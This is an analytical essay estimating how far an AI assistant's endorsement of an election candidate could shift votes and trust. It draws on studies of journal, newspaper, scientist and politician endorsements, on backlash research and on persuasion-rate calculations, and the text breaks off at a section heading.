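In October 2020 *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how the endorsement affected the journal's standing. In the summer of 2021 Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and half to read that *Nature* had redesigned its website and printed pages. He compared the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

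Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, trust that it was well informed rose by 0.11, and trust that it was unbiased barely changed. In a population evenly divided between the two groups, average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations. Oddly, Trump supporters lost more trust in the journal's knowledge than in its fairness, although an endorsement is little evidence of how well its editors understand biology. Their opinion of its fairness was already low, so it had less room to fall.

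Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, while the Delta variant was spreading. Participants could choose *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American hospital), news websites, any combination of these, or nothing. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 22.9% of those who had, which is 38% lower. The choice had some bearing on their health, so they were probably not just venting in a survey. But they could get similar information elsewhere for free, as chatbot users usually can.

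The endorsement also slightly reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. But reminding people of the endorsement had no significant effect on whether they believed a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate.

The endorsement reduced credibility without clearly changing what either group thought of the candidates. Zhang asked about the subjects it had covered, the pandemic and the use of science in government, and his results rule out a shift of more than about 0.12 standard deviations. He asked almost nine months after the election, when most people had firm opinions of both men. An endorsement that reached undecided voters before polling day might have had a larger effect.

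Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, recalculated the results from Zhang's data and found only trivial discrepancies. The fall in trust in *Nature* also appeared in all their further tests, including those that used a different statistical method or a different way of identifying each candidate's supporters. They found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had fallen too. Because they used data from the same participants, their work shows that the analysis was sound but not that another sample would react the same way.

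Before the experiment, Zhang asked people how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. In the recalculated results, Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who said it definitely had. This suggests that people learned something about the journal and were not just put in a partisan mood for a few minutes. Hardly anyone expects a leading AI assistant to endorse a candidate, so the novelty that would make its first endorsement persuasive would also increase the loss of trust.

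The experiment may also exaggerate the loss of trust. A reviewer quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* pointed out that it shows how an endorsement can affect trust, rather than how this one did in 2020, when many people never heard of it. Most participants had also probably never read *Nature* and had little except the message to judge it by. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year has her own evidence of how often it is right. That may be why ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect on economic questions after people read that it was biased against their party.

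### Scientists who post about politics

People can lose credibility by taking sides even without endorsing a candidate. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) found that 44% of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter took a position on at least one of five divisive issues, such as abortion or immigration, between 2016 and 2022. The study also asked 1,704 Americans to rate the credibility of invented scientists. Each profile included a short biography and a real tweet that signalled the scientist's politics, while the scientist's sex, field, seniority and university varied at random. The table compares the partisan scientists with a neutral one.

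| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

As with *Nature*, the scientists lost far more credibility with opponents than they gained with allies. Republicans even thought slightly less of a scientist who agreed with them too strongly. A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results. But the study used only one biography and one tweet for each political type, so the strongly Republican scientist's 39% penalty may be partly due to that particular tweet.

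Respondents penalised scientists just as much when the tweet concerned their own field as when it did not. An AI company therefore could not assume that its system's expertise in policy would lead people to forgive an endorsement.

Taking sides may also reduce a source's future reach. When Alabrese and colleagues showed similar profiles to 135 journalists, the journalists were 40% less likely to put a Republican scientist's opinion piece in a newsletter than a neutral scientist's. They were 2% less likely to include a Democratic scientist's piece, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. Most people would hear of an AI's endorsement through the news, and outlets on the other side might give its next endorsement less attention, or more hostile attention.

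The evidence is less clear on whether backing a policy reduces credibility as much as backing a candidate. A 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues found that climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility, except when they favoured nuclear power. Zhang suggests that telling people how to vote is a stronger and therefore riskier form of advocacy. By that reasoning, an assistant would lose less trust by taking a side on a ballot measure than by choosing between Ruiz and Hale. But Alabrese and colleagues found that economists lost credibility with Republicans just for sharing research whose findings Republicans disliked, so taking a side on a ballot measure that divides the parties might be no safer.

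### The *Washington Post*'s decision not to endorse

A source can also lose trust by declining to take a side. The *Washington Post* had endorsed a candidate in almost every presidential election since 1976, always a Democrat. Eleven days before the 2024 election, it announced that it would endorse nobody. Its editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, but its owner, Jeff Bezos, had decided against publishing one. NPR reported that more than 200,000 people cancelled their digital subscriptions within three days, about 8% of the paper's paid circulation. Bezos argued that endorsements don't change elections but do make a newspaper look biased.

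Many readers took the silence as a favour to Trump, which makes sense if they treated it as evidence. Suppose a reader thought that the paper would endorse someone 95% of the time if its owner didn't interfere, and that an owner who wanted to please Trump would keep it silent 80% of the time. Silence is then 16 times as likely if the owner wants to please Trump (80% versus 5%). A reader who had thought there was a 10% chance that the owner wanted to please Trump should raise that to 64%.

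The readers who left were mostly on the side the paper had always supported, whereas *Nature* lost the trust of its opponents. Some of the readers who left probably still trusted the paper's reporting and cancelled in protest, so the number of cancellations doesn't directly measure lost credibility.

An AI company whose assistant endorses a candidate once makes it harder to go back to being neutral. People learn nothing new when an assistant that has always refused to choose refuses again. But if it backed a Democrat for president in one election and nobody in the next, Democrats might suspect that the company had given in to pressure.

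### How trust falls with repeated endorsements

In the economic model in Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a listener doesn't know whether her adviser is a friend or an enemy, but she learns after each decision whether he told the truth. An enemy can build trust with honest advice on small matters, then deceive her when the stakes are high. A suspicious user could likewise suspect that a chatbot had given her years of good recipes to earn her trust before endorsing a candidate.

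Elections differ from Sobel's model because nobody finds out afterwards how the losing candidate would have governed. In a model by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, which Alabrese and colleagues cite, a source that contradicts its audience loses more credibility when the audience can't check who was right. A voter who wants to know whether an AI system is partisan has little evidence except its pattern of endorsements.

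Suppose a voter is 80% sure that an AI system is neutral, and that a partisan system would always endorse the Democrat while a neutral one would do so half the time. A partisan system is then twice as likely as a neutral one to endorse a Democrat, so each such endorsement halves her odds that the system is neutral. After four of them, those odds have fallen from 4:1 to 1:4, and she is only 20% sure that it is neutral.

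Each loss of confidence also weakens the next endorsement. In the table, a neutral system picks the better candidate 75% of the time, as in the earlier mayoral example. The third column shows how much the next endorsement multiplies the voter's odds that the Democrat is the better candidate. The last column shows how likely she must already consider this for the endorsement to win her vote.

| Democrats endorsed so far | Confidence that the system is neutral | Effect of the next endorsement on her odds | Starting belief needed to win her vote |
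|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | × 2.0 | above 0.33 |
| 1 | 67% | × 1.7 | above 0.38 |
| 2 | 50% | × 1.4 | above 0.42 |
| 3 | 33% | × 1.2 | above 0.45 |
| 4 | 20% | × 1.1 | above 0.47 |

A voter who gives the Democrat a 40% chance of being the better candidate would follow the first or second endorsement but not the third. By the fifth, the system could win over only people who were almost undecided.

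In this example, an endorsement of a Republican would completely restore her trust, because a partisan system never makes one. If a partisan system instead endorsed a Republican one time in ten, three endorsements of Democrats would lower her confidence from 80% to 41%, and a fourth endorsement, of a Republican, would bring it back to 77%. Two endorsements of each party, in any order, would raise it from 80% to 97%.

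Because taking sides can reduce a source's credibility, the source has a reason to balance its endorsements for the sake of appearances. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris models an adviser who shares the listener's interests but worries that honest advice will make him look biased. If he cares enough about his future influence, he says what a biased adviser would not say, whatever he believes, and the listener learns nothing. An AI company could protect its reputation by having its assistant endorse equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but voters who knew this would have less reason to follow any of the endorsements. Concern for reputation can also keep people quiet. Many of the 128 scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues said they hesitated to share political views online, and on average they expected a larger penalty than the experiment found.

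The calculation assumes that every race is a separate test. A neutral assistant that applied the same values to every race might still endorse one party's candidates most of the time, and a voter who allowed for this would lose confidence in its neutrality more slowly. But her confidence could also fall quickly. Under the original assumption, if she asked about five races and the assistant endorsed five Democrats, it would drop from 80% to 11% in a single answer.

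A voter's own politics matter too, because a source loses more trust among people who firmly disagree with its verdict. One endorsement of the Democrat would lower confidence in the system's neutrality from 80% to 55% for a voter who is 90% sure that the Republican is better, but only to 74% for a voter equally sure that the Democrat is better. The loss of trust in Zhang's experiment was similarly lopsided, except that Biden supporters gained a little trust. Perhaps they did not mind a partisan source if it was on their side, much as Democrats in the study of scientists rated Democratic and neutral scientists about equally.

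### How long the loss lasts

Nobody has measured how quickly an endorser regains trust. Zhang questioned people only once, minutes after they had read about *Nature*'s endorsement. He at first suggested that the effects would probably last, but deleted this after a reviewer objected. He has called for follow-up surveys.

Some of the loss would probably fade, because many participants would forget within weeks what a journal they never read had said about Biden. People would find it harder to forget an endorsement by an assistant they used every day, especially if the losing campaign kept reminding them of it.

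In the repeated-endorsement model, time alone doesn't restore the voter's confidence, which stays at 20% after four endorsements of Democrats until she sees evidence to the contrary. It can also recover if she thinks the source may have changed, for example because the company has a new owner or has released a new model. If she thought there was a 30% chance of such a change, and would trust the changed system as much as she originally trusted this one, her confidence would rise from 20% to 38%. AI companies replace their models often, so they have more chances than a newspaper to regain trust this way, if voters believe the source has really changed.

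The political reputations of AI companies have already changed quickly without any endorsements by their chatbots. In a poll of corporate reputations described by Axios (2026), OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company can evidently quarrel in public with one party's government without dividing its audience. The poll doesn't show whether a gap closes later.

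### Whether users choose systems that share their politics

Some people who lost trust in an assistant would stop using it, most likely those whose candidate it didn't endorse. Suppose 200,000 voters in the mayoral race use an assistant, half of them supporting Ruiz and half Hale, and it endorses Ruiz. If 38% of Hale's supporters stopped using it, the same percentage by which requests for *Nature*'s article fell, 62,000 of them would remain. At a persuasion rate of 5%, the assistant's next endorsement of a candidate from Ruiz's party would move 3,100 votes instead of 5,000. The real reduction might be smaller, since the people most likely to leave are firm opponents who would not have switched anyway.

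Users could easily leave a chatbot that took sides. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. The shares for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%, and only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user already uses more than two. But people who say they would stop using a product often carry on. Users of the covertly steered chatbot described earlier were slightly less willing to keep using it but sent about as many messages.

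There is little sign so far that AI use among the public as a whole divides by party. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found a larger gap in late 2025, when 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI regularly. The gap disappeared after they accounted for education, industry and occupation, so it probably reflects people's jobs more than their politics.

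Those figures cover AI in general, but sorting would show up in which system people choose, and there is little evidence on that. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, an undated market-research report, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, which suggests that its audience is broadly mixed.

Clearer differences appear among people who work in politics. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 American political consultants, found that 25% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats used Grok. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to use Claude (45% to 34%) and ChatGPT (77% to 67%). A smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals, described in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, found a wider gap for Grok, which about 45% of Republicans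 and 4% of Democrats used. Democrats in that survey overwhelmingly preferred Claude, but unlike in the AAPC survey, Republicans seemed to favour ChatGPT.

The two surveys' results are consistent for Grok but not for ChatGPT, so only the partisan gap for Grok looks reliable. Even that gap may not hold among ordinary users, who think about politics far less than consultants do. It does fit with how Grok has developed. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots, and Grok was the only mainstream one that had shifted noticeably as power changed hands in Washington. Some newer chatbots on conservative social media sites are openly political, though their performance is uneven.

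If Grok had five Republican users for every Democrat in the general public, as it did among the consultants, only about one in six of its partisan users would be on the other side when it endorsed a Republican, compared with one in two for an assistant whose users were evenly divided. If it endorsed a Democrat, it would have five times as many opponents to persuade, and the endorsement would surprise nearly all of them.

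## When an endorsement drives voters away

A voter who stops trusting an AI assistant because it endorsed Ruiz for mayor may still vote for Ruiz. In that case, Ruiz doesn't lose a vote, but the assistant will have less influence over the voter next time.

A voter who dislikes the assistant could react to its endorsement in three ways. She could ignore it. She could trust the assistant less but vote as she had planned, much as Trump supporters lost trust in *Nature* without clearly changing their opinion of the candidates. Or she could vote for Hale when she would otherwise have voted for Ruiz or stayed home. Only the third is backlash, which means that the endorsement moves votes away from the endorsed side.

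The people angriest about an endorsement of Ruiz are often committed Hale supporters, whose votes Ruiz would not have won anyway. Backlash can hurt Ruiz only by driving away Ruiz's own supporters, pushing undecided voters toward Hale, or bringing out Hale supporters who would not otherwise have voted.

Backlash can be rational. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 60% chance that Ruiz is the better candidate for her, and a well-informed source announces that it wants Ruiz to win. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the source wants what she wants, its support for Ruiz is a reason to prefer Hale. By the same rule as in the earlier examples, her estimate for Ruiz falls to 39%, and she votes for Hale. Other voters may not want to be on the same side as people they dislike. Studies can seldom separate these motives, but both affect the vote count in the same way.

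### Endorsements from the other party's leaders

For *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Nicholson ran survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election to test how support from John McCain or Barack Obama affected people's opinions of a policy. People turned against a policy when the other party's candidate supported it, but their own candidate's support did not win them over. In a post about the study, Nicholson attributes this opposition to dislike of the other party's leaders. But the experiments measured opinions about policies, and a voter gives up much less by dropping a policy than by dropping her party's candidate.

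Donald Trump's endorsements in the 2018 congressional elections provide evidence from real votes. He endorsed 80 candidates, more than half of them on Twitter, whereas Obama had endorsed 16 in 2010, all at local events. Ballard, Hassell and Heseltine (2021), in *The Limited Power of Trump's Endorsements*, found that endorsed Republicans raised more money from more donors immediately afterwards, but so did their Democratic opponents, many of whom used the endorsement in their own fundraising appeals. Turnout rose, particularly in Senate races, and the endorsed candidates' vote share fell by more than 2.3 percentage points. By this estimate, 15 Republicans who lost might have won without the endorsement.

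The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The Conversation's *Does a Trump endorsement make a difference?* puts it at almost 2.5 points and 16 seats. It also calculates that Tom MacArthur, a New Jersey congressman who lost by 1.3 points, would have won by about 1.2 points without Trump's endorsement. That is a 2.5-point change in his margin, but a 2.5-point fall in his vote share would have changed the margin by about 5 points. If the 2.5 points are a change in margin, the endorsements lost candidates half as many votes as a 2.5-point fall in vote share would have.

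Trump favoured likely winners and close races when choosing whom to endorse, according to the study's abstract in Lewis's *Rocked by the Vote* (2020). The researchers compared endorsed candidates with others in similar districts, but the Republicans he endorsed may already have been closer to him, and voters may have punished them for that rather than for the endorsement. Heseltine's follow-up, *Assessing Trump's presidential endorsements while in and out of office (2018–2022)* (2023), gives a smaller penalty of about 1.5 points. Lewis also summarises a study by Alan Abramowitz and Costas Panagopoulos, who found that Trump's campaign visits in 2018 raised neither turnout nor support for Republican Senate candidates.

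The same follow-up found that Trump's endorsement consistently and substantially helped candidates in Republican primaries. His candidates won 96% of their primaries in 2026 (Conroy and Yang, 2026, *Trump's endorsees won 96% of their primaries in 2026*), though his habit of backing likely winners inflates that figure.

A Politico poll from May 2026 shows both reactions. It asked people to choose between two hypothetical House candidates with different backers. Trump's support made his own 2024 voters 22% more likely to pick a candidate and Kamala Harris's voters 55% less likely, according to Liberty Nation's *The Flip Side of a Trump Endorsement*. Political Wire's *Trump’s Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts* (2026) reports that, in Politico's findings, endorsements from other prominent politicians and interest groups could also drive away more support than they attracted. But most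 Harris voters would reject a Republican in a real election whether or not Trump endorsed him, so the poll probably exaggerates how many votes his endorsement would move.

Voters can also take Trump's support as a sign of how a candidate will behave in Congress. They would learn less about how Ruiz would govern from an AI system's support, unless they suspected that the system's developer expected something from her. Hale's campaign would have good reason to encourage that suspicion, just as Democrats publicised Trump's endorsements.

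### Endorsements from abroad

Voters may also resent an endorser for being foreign. Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, studied how Americans react when another country takes sides in their elections. Participants read about how China, Turkey or Pakistan behaved during an imaginary 2024 presidential race. When the country stayed out, 5% disapproved of its behaviour. Disapproval was 35 points higher when it endorsed a candidate and 52 points higher when it added a threat, according to the researchers' account on Election Law Blog. People were more likely to condemn a country that helped the other party than one that helped their own.

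These answers measure anger at the country, not votes against the candidate it endorsed. In later experiments, described in *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help*, Tomz and Weeks measured support for a hypothetical presidential candidate who had asked another country for help, such as an endorsement or an investigation of the opponent. Even when there was no doubt about the request, 73% of Democratic voters and 76% of Republican voters still preferred their own party's candidate. Some of the others would have preferred someone else even without the request, so it drove away less than 27% of Democratic voters and less than 24% of Republican voters.

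The people who abandoned the candidate were swing voters and members of the candidate's own party, since members of the other party had no support to withdraw. Candidates lost less support for seeking help from an ally such as Canada than from China or Russia. Many voters consider it wrong for a candidate to seek foreign help at all, so a candidate whom an AI system endorsed without being asked would probably lose less support.

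Single elections are much weaker evidence than these experiments. In 2016 Obama urged British voters to stay in the European Union, and they voted to leave, but nobody knows how they would have voted if he had said nothing. Susan Wright, a Texas Republican whom Trump endorsed in 2021, lost a runoff to another Republican. The Conversation reports that Trump blamed Democratic voters, while some of his allies blamed Republican infighting. The result alone doesn't show which explanation was right, or whether Wright would have lost by more without Trump's endorsement.

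### Facts that people do not want to hear

Other research suggests that backlash is rare. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, trace the idea to a 1940s study that reported "boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting a false belief about weapons in Iraq could strengthen it. But other researchers ran 36 versions of that experiment on a range of issues and found the effect in only one.

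Guess and Coppock ran three experiments to look for backlash. Soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, they surveyed about 2,100 Americans and showed roughly two-thirds of them invented research on whether gun laws reduce deaths and injuries. In the other two experiments, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage and 686 read research on whether the death penalty deters crime. *Errata* gives these last two counts among small corrections that do not affect the conclusions. The researchers analysed supporters and opponents separately because theories of backlash predict that evidence will harden the views of people who disagree with it.

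Of the 24 estimated effects, 23 went in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. For example, some opponents of a higher minimum wage watched two videos in favour of it, one presented by Robert Reich, a left-leaning former labour secretary. They ended up 0.77 points more favourable on a seven-point scale than opponents who had watched one video from each side. Evidence against stricter gun laws had its clearest effect on people who supported them, whose support fell by 7 or 8 percentage points.

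Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide some people who moved in the direction opposite to the one intended, so they conclude only that backlash is the exception. The average is still the right measure for an election forecast, because these voters change the result only if they outnumber the people who were persuaded.

Guess and Coppock also distinguish their findings from research on partisan cues, in which people learn only what a party or its leader thinks. This distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict with Nicholson. People can judge a graph or an argument for themselves even if they dislike its source, but if they know only that McCain supports a policy, they can judge only McCain. Baxter-King's COVID-19 experiments fit this explanation, since facts moved supporters of both parties the same way while endorsements divided them or backfired. Similarly, ChatGPT's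 economic arguments still persuaded people who were warned that it was biased against their party, though less than without the warning.

An AI endorsement without reasons is more like McCain's name than like the graphs. It is therefore more likely to cause a backlash than the trials of AI persuasion suggest, because nearly all of those trials gave people arguments. Publishing the reasons should reduce the risk among people who read them, but many would see only a headline.

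### Whose side an AI system would seem to be on

Whether an AI endorsement drove voters away would depend on whom they thought it came from. Many voters would probably take an endorsement by Grok as Elon Musk's own, so the research on party leaders would be the closest comparison. Readers of the *Washington Post* similarly blamed its owner when the paper decided not to endorse a presidential candidate in 2024.

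ChatGPT and Claude have weaker links to a party, and voters might judge them by what they think of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the companies' reputations could change quickly, because an endorsement would suggest which side the company was on. If ChatGPT endorsed a Democrat, a Republican who had never thought of it as political would immediately have a reason to.

Outside the United States, an endorsement from any of these systems would also be foreign. A German or Canadian voter might ask why an American company was choosing her government. Americans would probably react more strongly to a Chinese system, if they responded to AI companies as they did to countries in Tomz and Weeks's experiments.

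Some voters might object to any machine taking part in politics. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to discuss it. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or a chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. The table shows the effect of each change on a scale from 1 to 7.

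| Participant's reaction | Chatbot instead of person, US | Chatbot instead of person, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Finds it acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Expects a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Feels a threat to their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
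| Would avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Thinks worse of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

Neither effect of a chatbot on willingness to take part is statistically significant, nor is the effect of persuasion on Americans' willingness. All the other effects are significant. People disapproved of the chatbot but were no less willing to talk to it. Willingness was low to begin with, so it may have had little room to fall. Even so, a company could see steady use of its assistant after an endorsement and not notice that people thought worse of the company.

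The harm to the organisation's reputation was about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, less than the drop in Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*. The harm was greater among people who considered AI risky.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to object to a machine that tried to persuade them by more than the sum of their objections to machines and to persuasion. They found no sign of this. In Britain the two objections partly overlapped, so using a chatbot lowered the organisation's rating by about 0.63 points when the aim was to inform and 0.33 when it was to persuade. Using a chatbot to persuade still got the worst ratings overall.

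These results show that people disapprove of AI in political campaigning, but participants were not asked how they would vote. They only read about the conversations, and the campaign always opposed their view. They were also judging a campaign that had chosen to use AI to contact voters. Someone who asks her own assistant about the mayoral race has started the conversation herself and may object less.

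### When backlash cancels the gain

An endorsement helps a candidate only if it wins more votes than it drives away. If everyone hears it, and people with no opinion of the source do not react, the rule is:

**net shift = (share who trust the source × their shift towards the endorsed side) − (share who distrust it × their shift away)**

Each shift is the change in the endorsed side's vote share within that group, including people who already agreed.

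Suppose a million people vote for mayor. Of these, 40% trust the assistant that endorses Ruiz, 30% distrust it, and the rest have no opinion. Ruiz's vote share rises by 3 points among those who trust it, so she gains 12,000 votes. It falls by 3.5 points among those who distrust it, so she loses 10,500. Her net gain is 1,500 votes, or 0.15 points, even though 100,000 more people trust the assistant than distrust it. If the people who distrust it had ignored the endorsement, she would have gained 1.2 points. If her share among them had fallen by 4 points, she would have gained nothing.

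The same rule explains how Trump's endorsement can help in a primary and hurt in a general election. If the Politico percentages are read as points, a candidate he endorses loses 16.5 points in an electorate split evenly between his voters and Harris's, but gains about 18 in a primary where 95% of voters are his. The gains and losses would cancel out if his voters outnumbered hers by 2.5 to 1. These figures exaggerate the effect in a real election, for the reason given above, but they show how much it depends on who is voting.

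The number of votes lost also depends on which candidate the people who distrust the assistant already support. If 90% of those 300,000 people support Hale, only 30,000 are Ruiz voters, and more than a third of them would have to switch for her to lose 10,500 votes. That would be a very strong reaction to an endorsement. If half support Ruiz, only 7% of her supporters in this group would have to switch. General distrust of AI could therefore lose her more votes than equally common distrust that follows party lines. Verasight found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally uncomfortable with letting a chatbot influence their vote, so an AI endorser may face the more general kind of distrust.

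Where distrust does follow party lines, most backlash would have to come from higher turnout among the opponent's supporters, as it seems to have done in 2018. This hurts the endorsed candidate less than losing her own supporters to the opponent would. If Ruiz gained 12,000 votes from Hale and 10,500 additional Hale supporters turned out, she would still lead by 13,500. If 10,500 of her own supporters switched to Hale instead, she would lead by only 3,000.

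People who ask an assistant how to vote mostly trust it, so its endorsement should drive few of them away. People who distrust it would mainly hear about the endorsement from the news or the opposing campaign. Few of them would hear about an endorsement for county judge, so it could gain more votes than it lost even if more people distrusted the assistant than trusted it.

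## An estimate of the votes an AI endorsement could move

Persuasion rates in the most comparable cases range from about 1% to about 21%, and in one case the endorsed candidates lost votes. The table marks the studies that randomly chose who received the message.

| Message and setting | Study | Effect on those reached (points) | Persuasion rate | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* for Gore, 2000 | Knight and Chiang | 0.5 | 2.0% | No |
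| *Denver Post* for Gore, 2000 | Knight and Chiang | 3.1 | 6.5% | No |
| Papers moving to Nixon, 1968 | Sprick Schuster and Collins | 8.6 | about 13% | No |
| Four British papers moving to Labour, 1997 | Ladd and Lenz | 8.6 to 10.9 | 17% to 21% | No |
| Oprah Winfrey for Obama, 2008 primaries | Garthwaite and Moore | about 3 among all voters | too uncertain | No |
| Trump for Republicans in Congress, 2018 | Ballard and colleagues | −2.3 among all voters | negative | No |
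| Democratic Party for an imaginary candidate | Kousser and colleagues | 8.6 | about 12% | Yes |
| Mailed guides to Oregon's ballot measures, 2008 | Rogers and Middleton | about 3 | about 6% | Yes |
| British voting advice application, 2024 | Germann and colleagues | 3.7 at once, 1.6 by the election | not calculated | Yes |
| Chatbot arguing for a presidential candidate, 2024 | Lin and colleagues | 1 voter in 25 won over | 4% to 8% | Yes |
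| One open chatbot conversation on basic income, 2026 | Velez and colleagues | 21 | about 21% | Yes |
| Eight weeks of covert remarks on basic income, 2026 | Velez and colleagues | 1, not significant | about 1% | Yes |

The two basic-income rates roughly equal the effects because the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so hardly anyone already agreed with it. Only the Oregon study combines a real recommendation, random assignment and counted votes, so its 6% is the most reliable figure in the table. But that study covers ballot measures that most voters knew little about.

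### The formula

**change in vote share = reach × share of those reached who do not already support the endorsed side × persuasion rate − backlash**

This assumes that everyone persuaded would otherwise have voted for the opponent, so the margin changes by twice as much as the vote share. Backlash is the reach multiplied by the share of those reached who already support the endorsed side and by the share of those supporters who leave.

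The rates for newspapers and mailed guides already reflect votes gained minus votes lost. Subtracting backlash from them would count it twice, so the middle and high estimates below subtract nothing. Two of the low estimates subtract some, in case an AI system provokes a backlash that newspapers did not.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that a persuasion rate is an average for one audience and one message and can change with either. Their figures for NTV, a Russian television channel that opposed the government in 1999, also changed between two versions of their survey article. In the working paper, NTV raised the opposition's vote by 2.2 points and reached an extra 20% of voters, a persuasion rate of 10.2%. In the published version, it raised the vote by 6.3 points and reached an extra 47%, a rate of 7.7%. The first rate is about a third higher than the second, so an estimate can evidently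 be off by that much even before it is applied to AI.

### An endorsement to people who ask, at 2026 levels of use

About 3% of American adults asked a chatbot for suggestions on how to vote in the 2026 midterms. Suppose the same share of voters in the mayoral race did so and the assistant endorsed Ruiz to all of them. If half of them already supported her and 5% of the rest switched to her, her vote share would rise by 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.075 percentage points. In a city with a million voters, that is 750 votes.

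Half is a reasonable share because Republicans and Democrats use chatbots about equally. The 5% rate comes from the low end of the range for persuasive conversations, since people who ask would usually hear the reasons too. If only half of these people used the assistant, its endorsement would add about 0.04 points.

The low estimate counts only people who ask a chatbot to name a candidate, perhaps 0.15% of adults. It uses a 2% rate because much of a conversation's effect fades within a month. This gives 15 votes in a million. The high estimate counts the 8% of adults who, Van Green reported, used chatbots for any election information. It uses a 10% rate because about one voter in ten changed their stated choice in the Canadian and Polish experiments. Ruiz would then gain 0.4 points.

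### A public verdict that half the electorate hears

If a leading AI system endorsed a presidential candidate, far more people would hear about the endorsement than would ask the system whom it supported. Half the electorate might hear about it. That figure is a guess, in line with the share of voters in 1968 who said their newspaper had favoured a candidate.

By the newspaper formula, a source that people thought equally likely to endorse either candidate would shift its regular audience by 2.3 points, a persuasion rate of about 4.6%. If half of those who heard the verdict used the assistant regularly and responded at that rate, and the other half saw only a headline and responded a third as strongly, the average would be about 3%, which can serve as a middle estimate. The "third as strongly" is another guess, but the result falls within the limit of 2% to 4% suggested by the results for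 chatbots that argued without facts.

At 3%, the endorsed candidate's vote share rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.75 percentage points. That would be more than a million votes in an American presidential election.

For the low estimate, suppose that only 1% of the other side's supporters who hear the verdict switch, while 2% of the candidate's own supporters who hear it leave. The candidate gains 0.25 points and loses 0.5, a net loss of 0.25 points. Both rates are guesses, but a net loss is plausible given what happened to the Republicans whom Trump endorsed in 2018.

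A rate of 20% would add 5 points to the candidate's vote share and 10 to the margin, enough to decide almost any competitive race.

### Why 20% is an upper bound

The 20% rate comes from a survey that included only 211 readers of the four British papers that switched to Labour in 1997, and researchers dispute how much those papers influenced votes. The rate for the *Sun* alone was about 12%. Both figures include the effect of slanted coverage as well as the endorsement.

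Researchers also disagree about when the readers moved. Progressive Britain's *still shining* (2009) argues that newspapers influence readers slowly, over a year or two, and that the *Sun*'s praise for Blair won few votes during the campaign. It puts the swing to Labour among regular *Sun* readers at three points over the year or so before the election. John Curtice, whose working paper Ladd and Lenz cite, also found that the *Sun* lost the Conservatives votes when he measured from before the campaign began. Ladd and Lenz date the change later, because the gap between readers and non-readers had not grown by 1996. But if a year of favourable coverage caused most of the shift, the rate for the endorsement alone was much lower than 20%.

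The open conversation about basic income had a similar rate, but that rate came from a sustained argument about an unfamiliar policy, with people who were paid to take part. An AI verdict would reach 20% in a presidential race only if people who had merely heard about it responded as strongly as those participants, or as the regular readers of the four British papers. The evidence gives little reason to expect that, though it doesn't rule it out.

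### A contest that voters know little about

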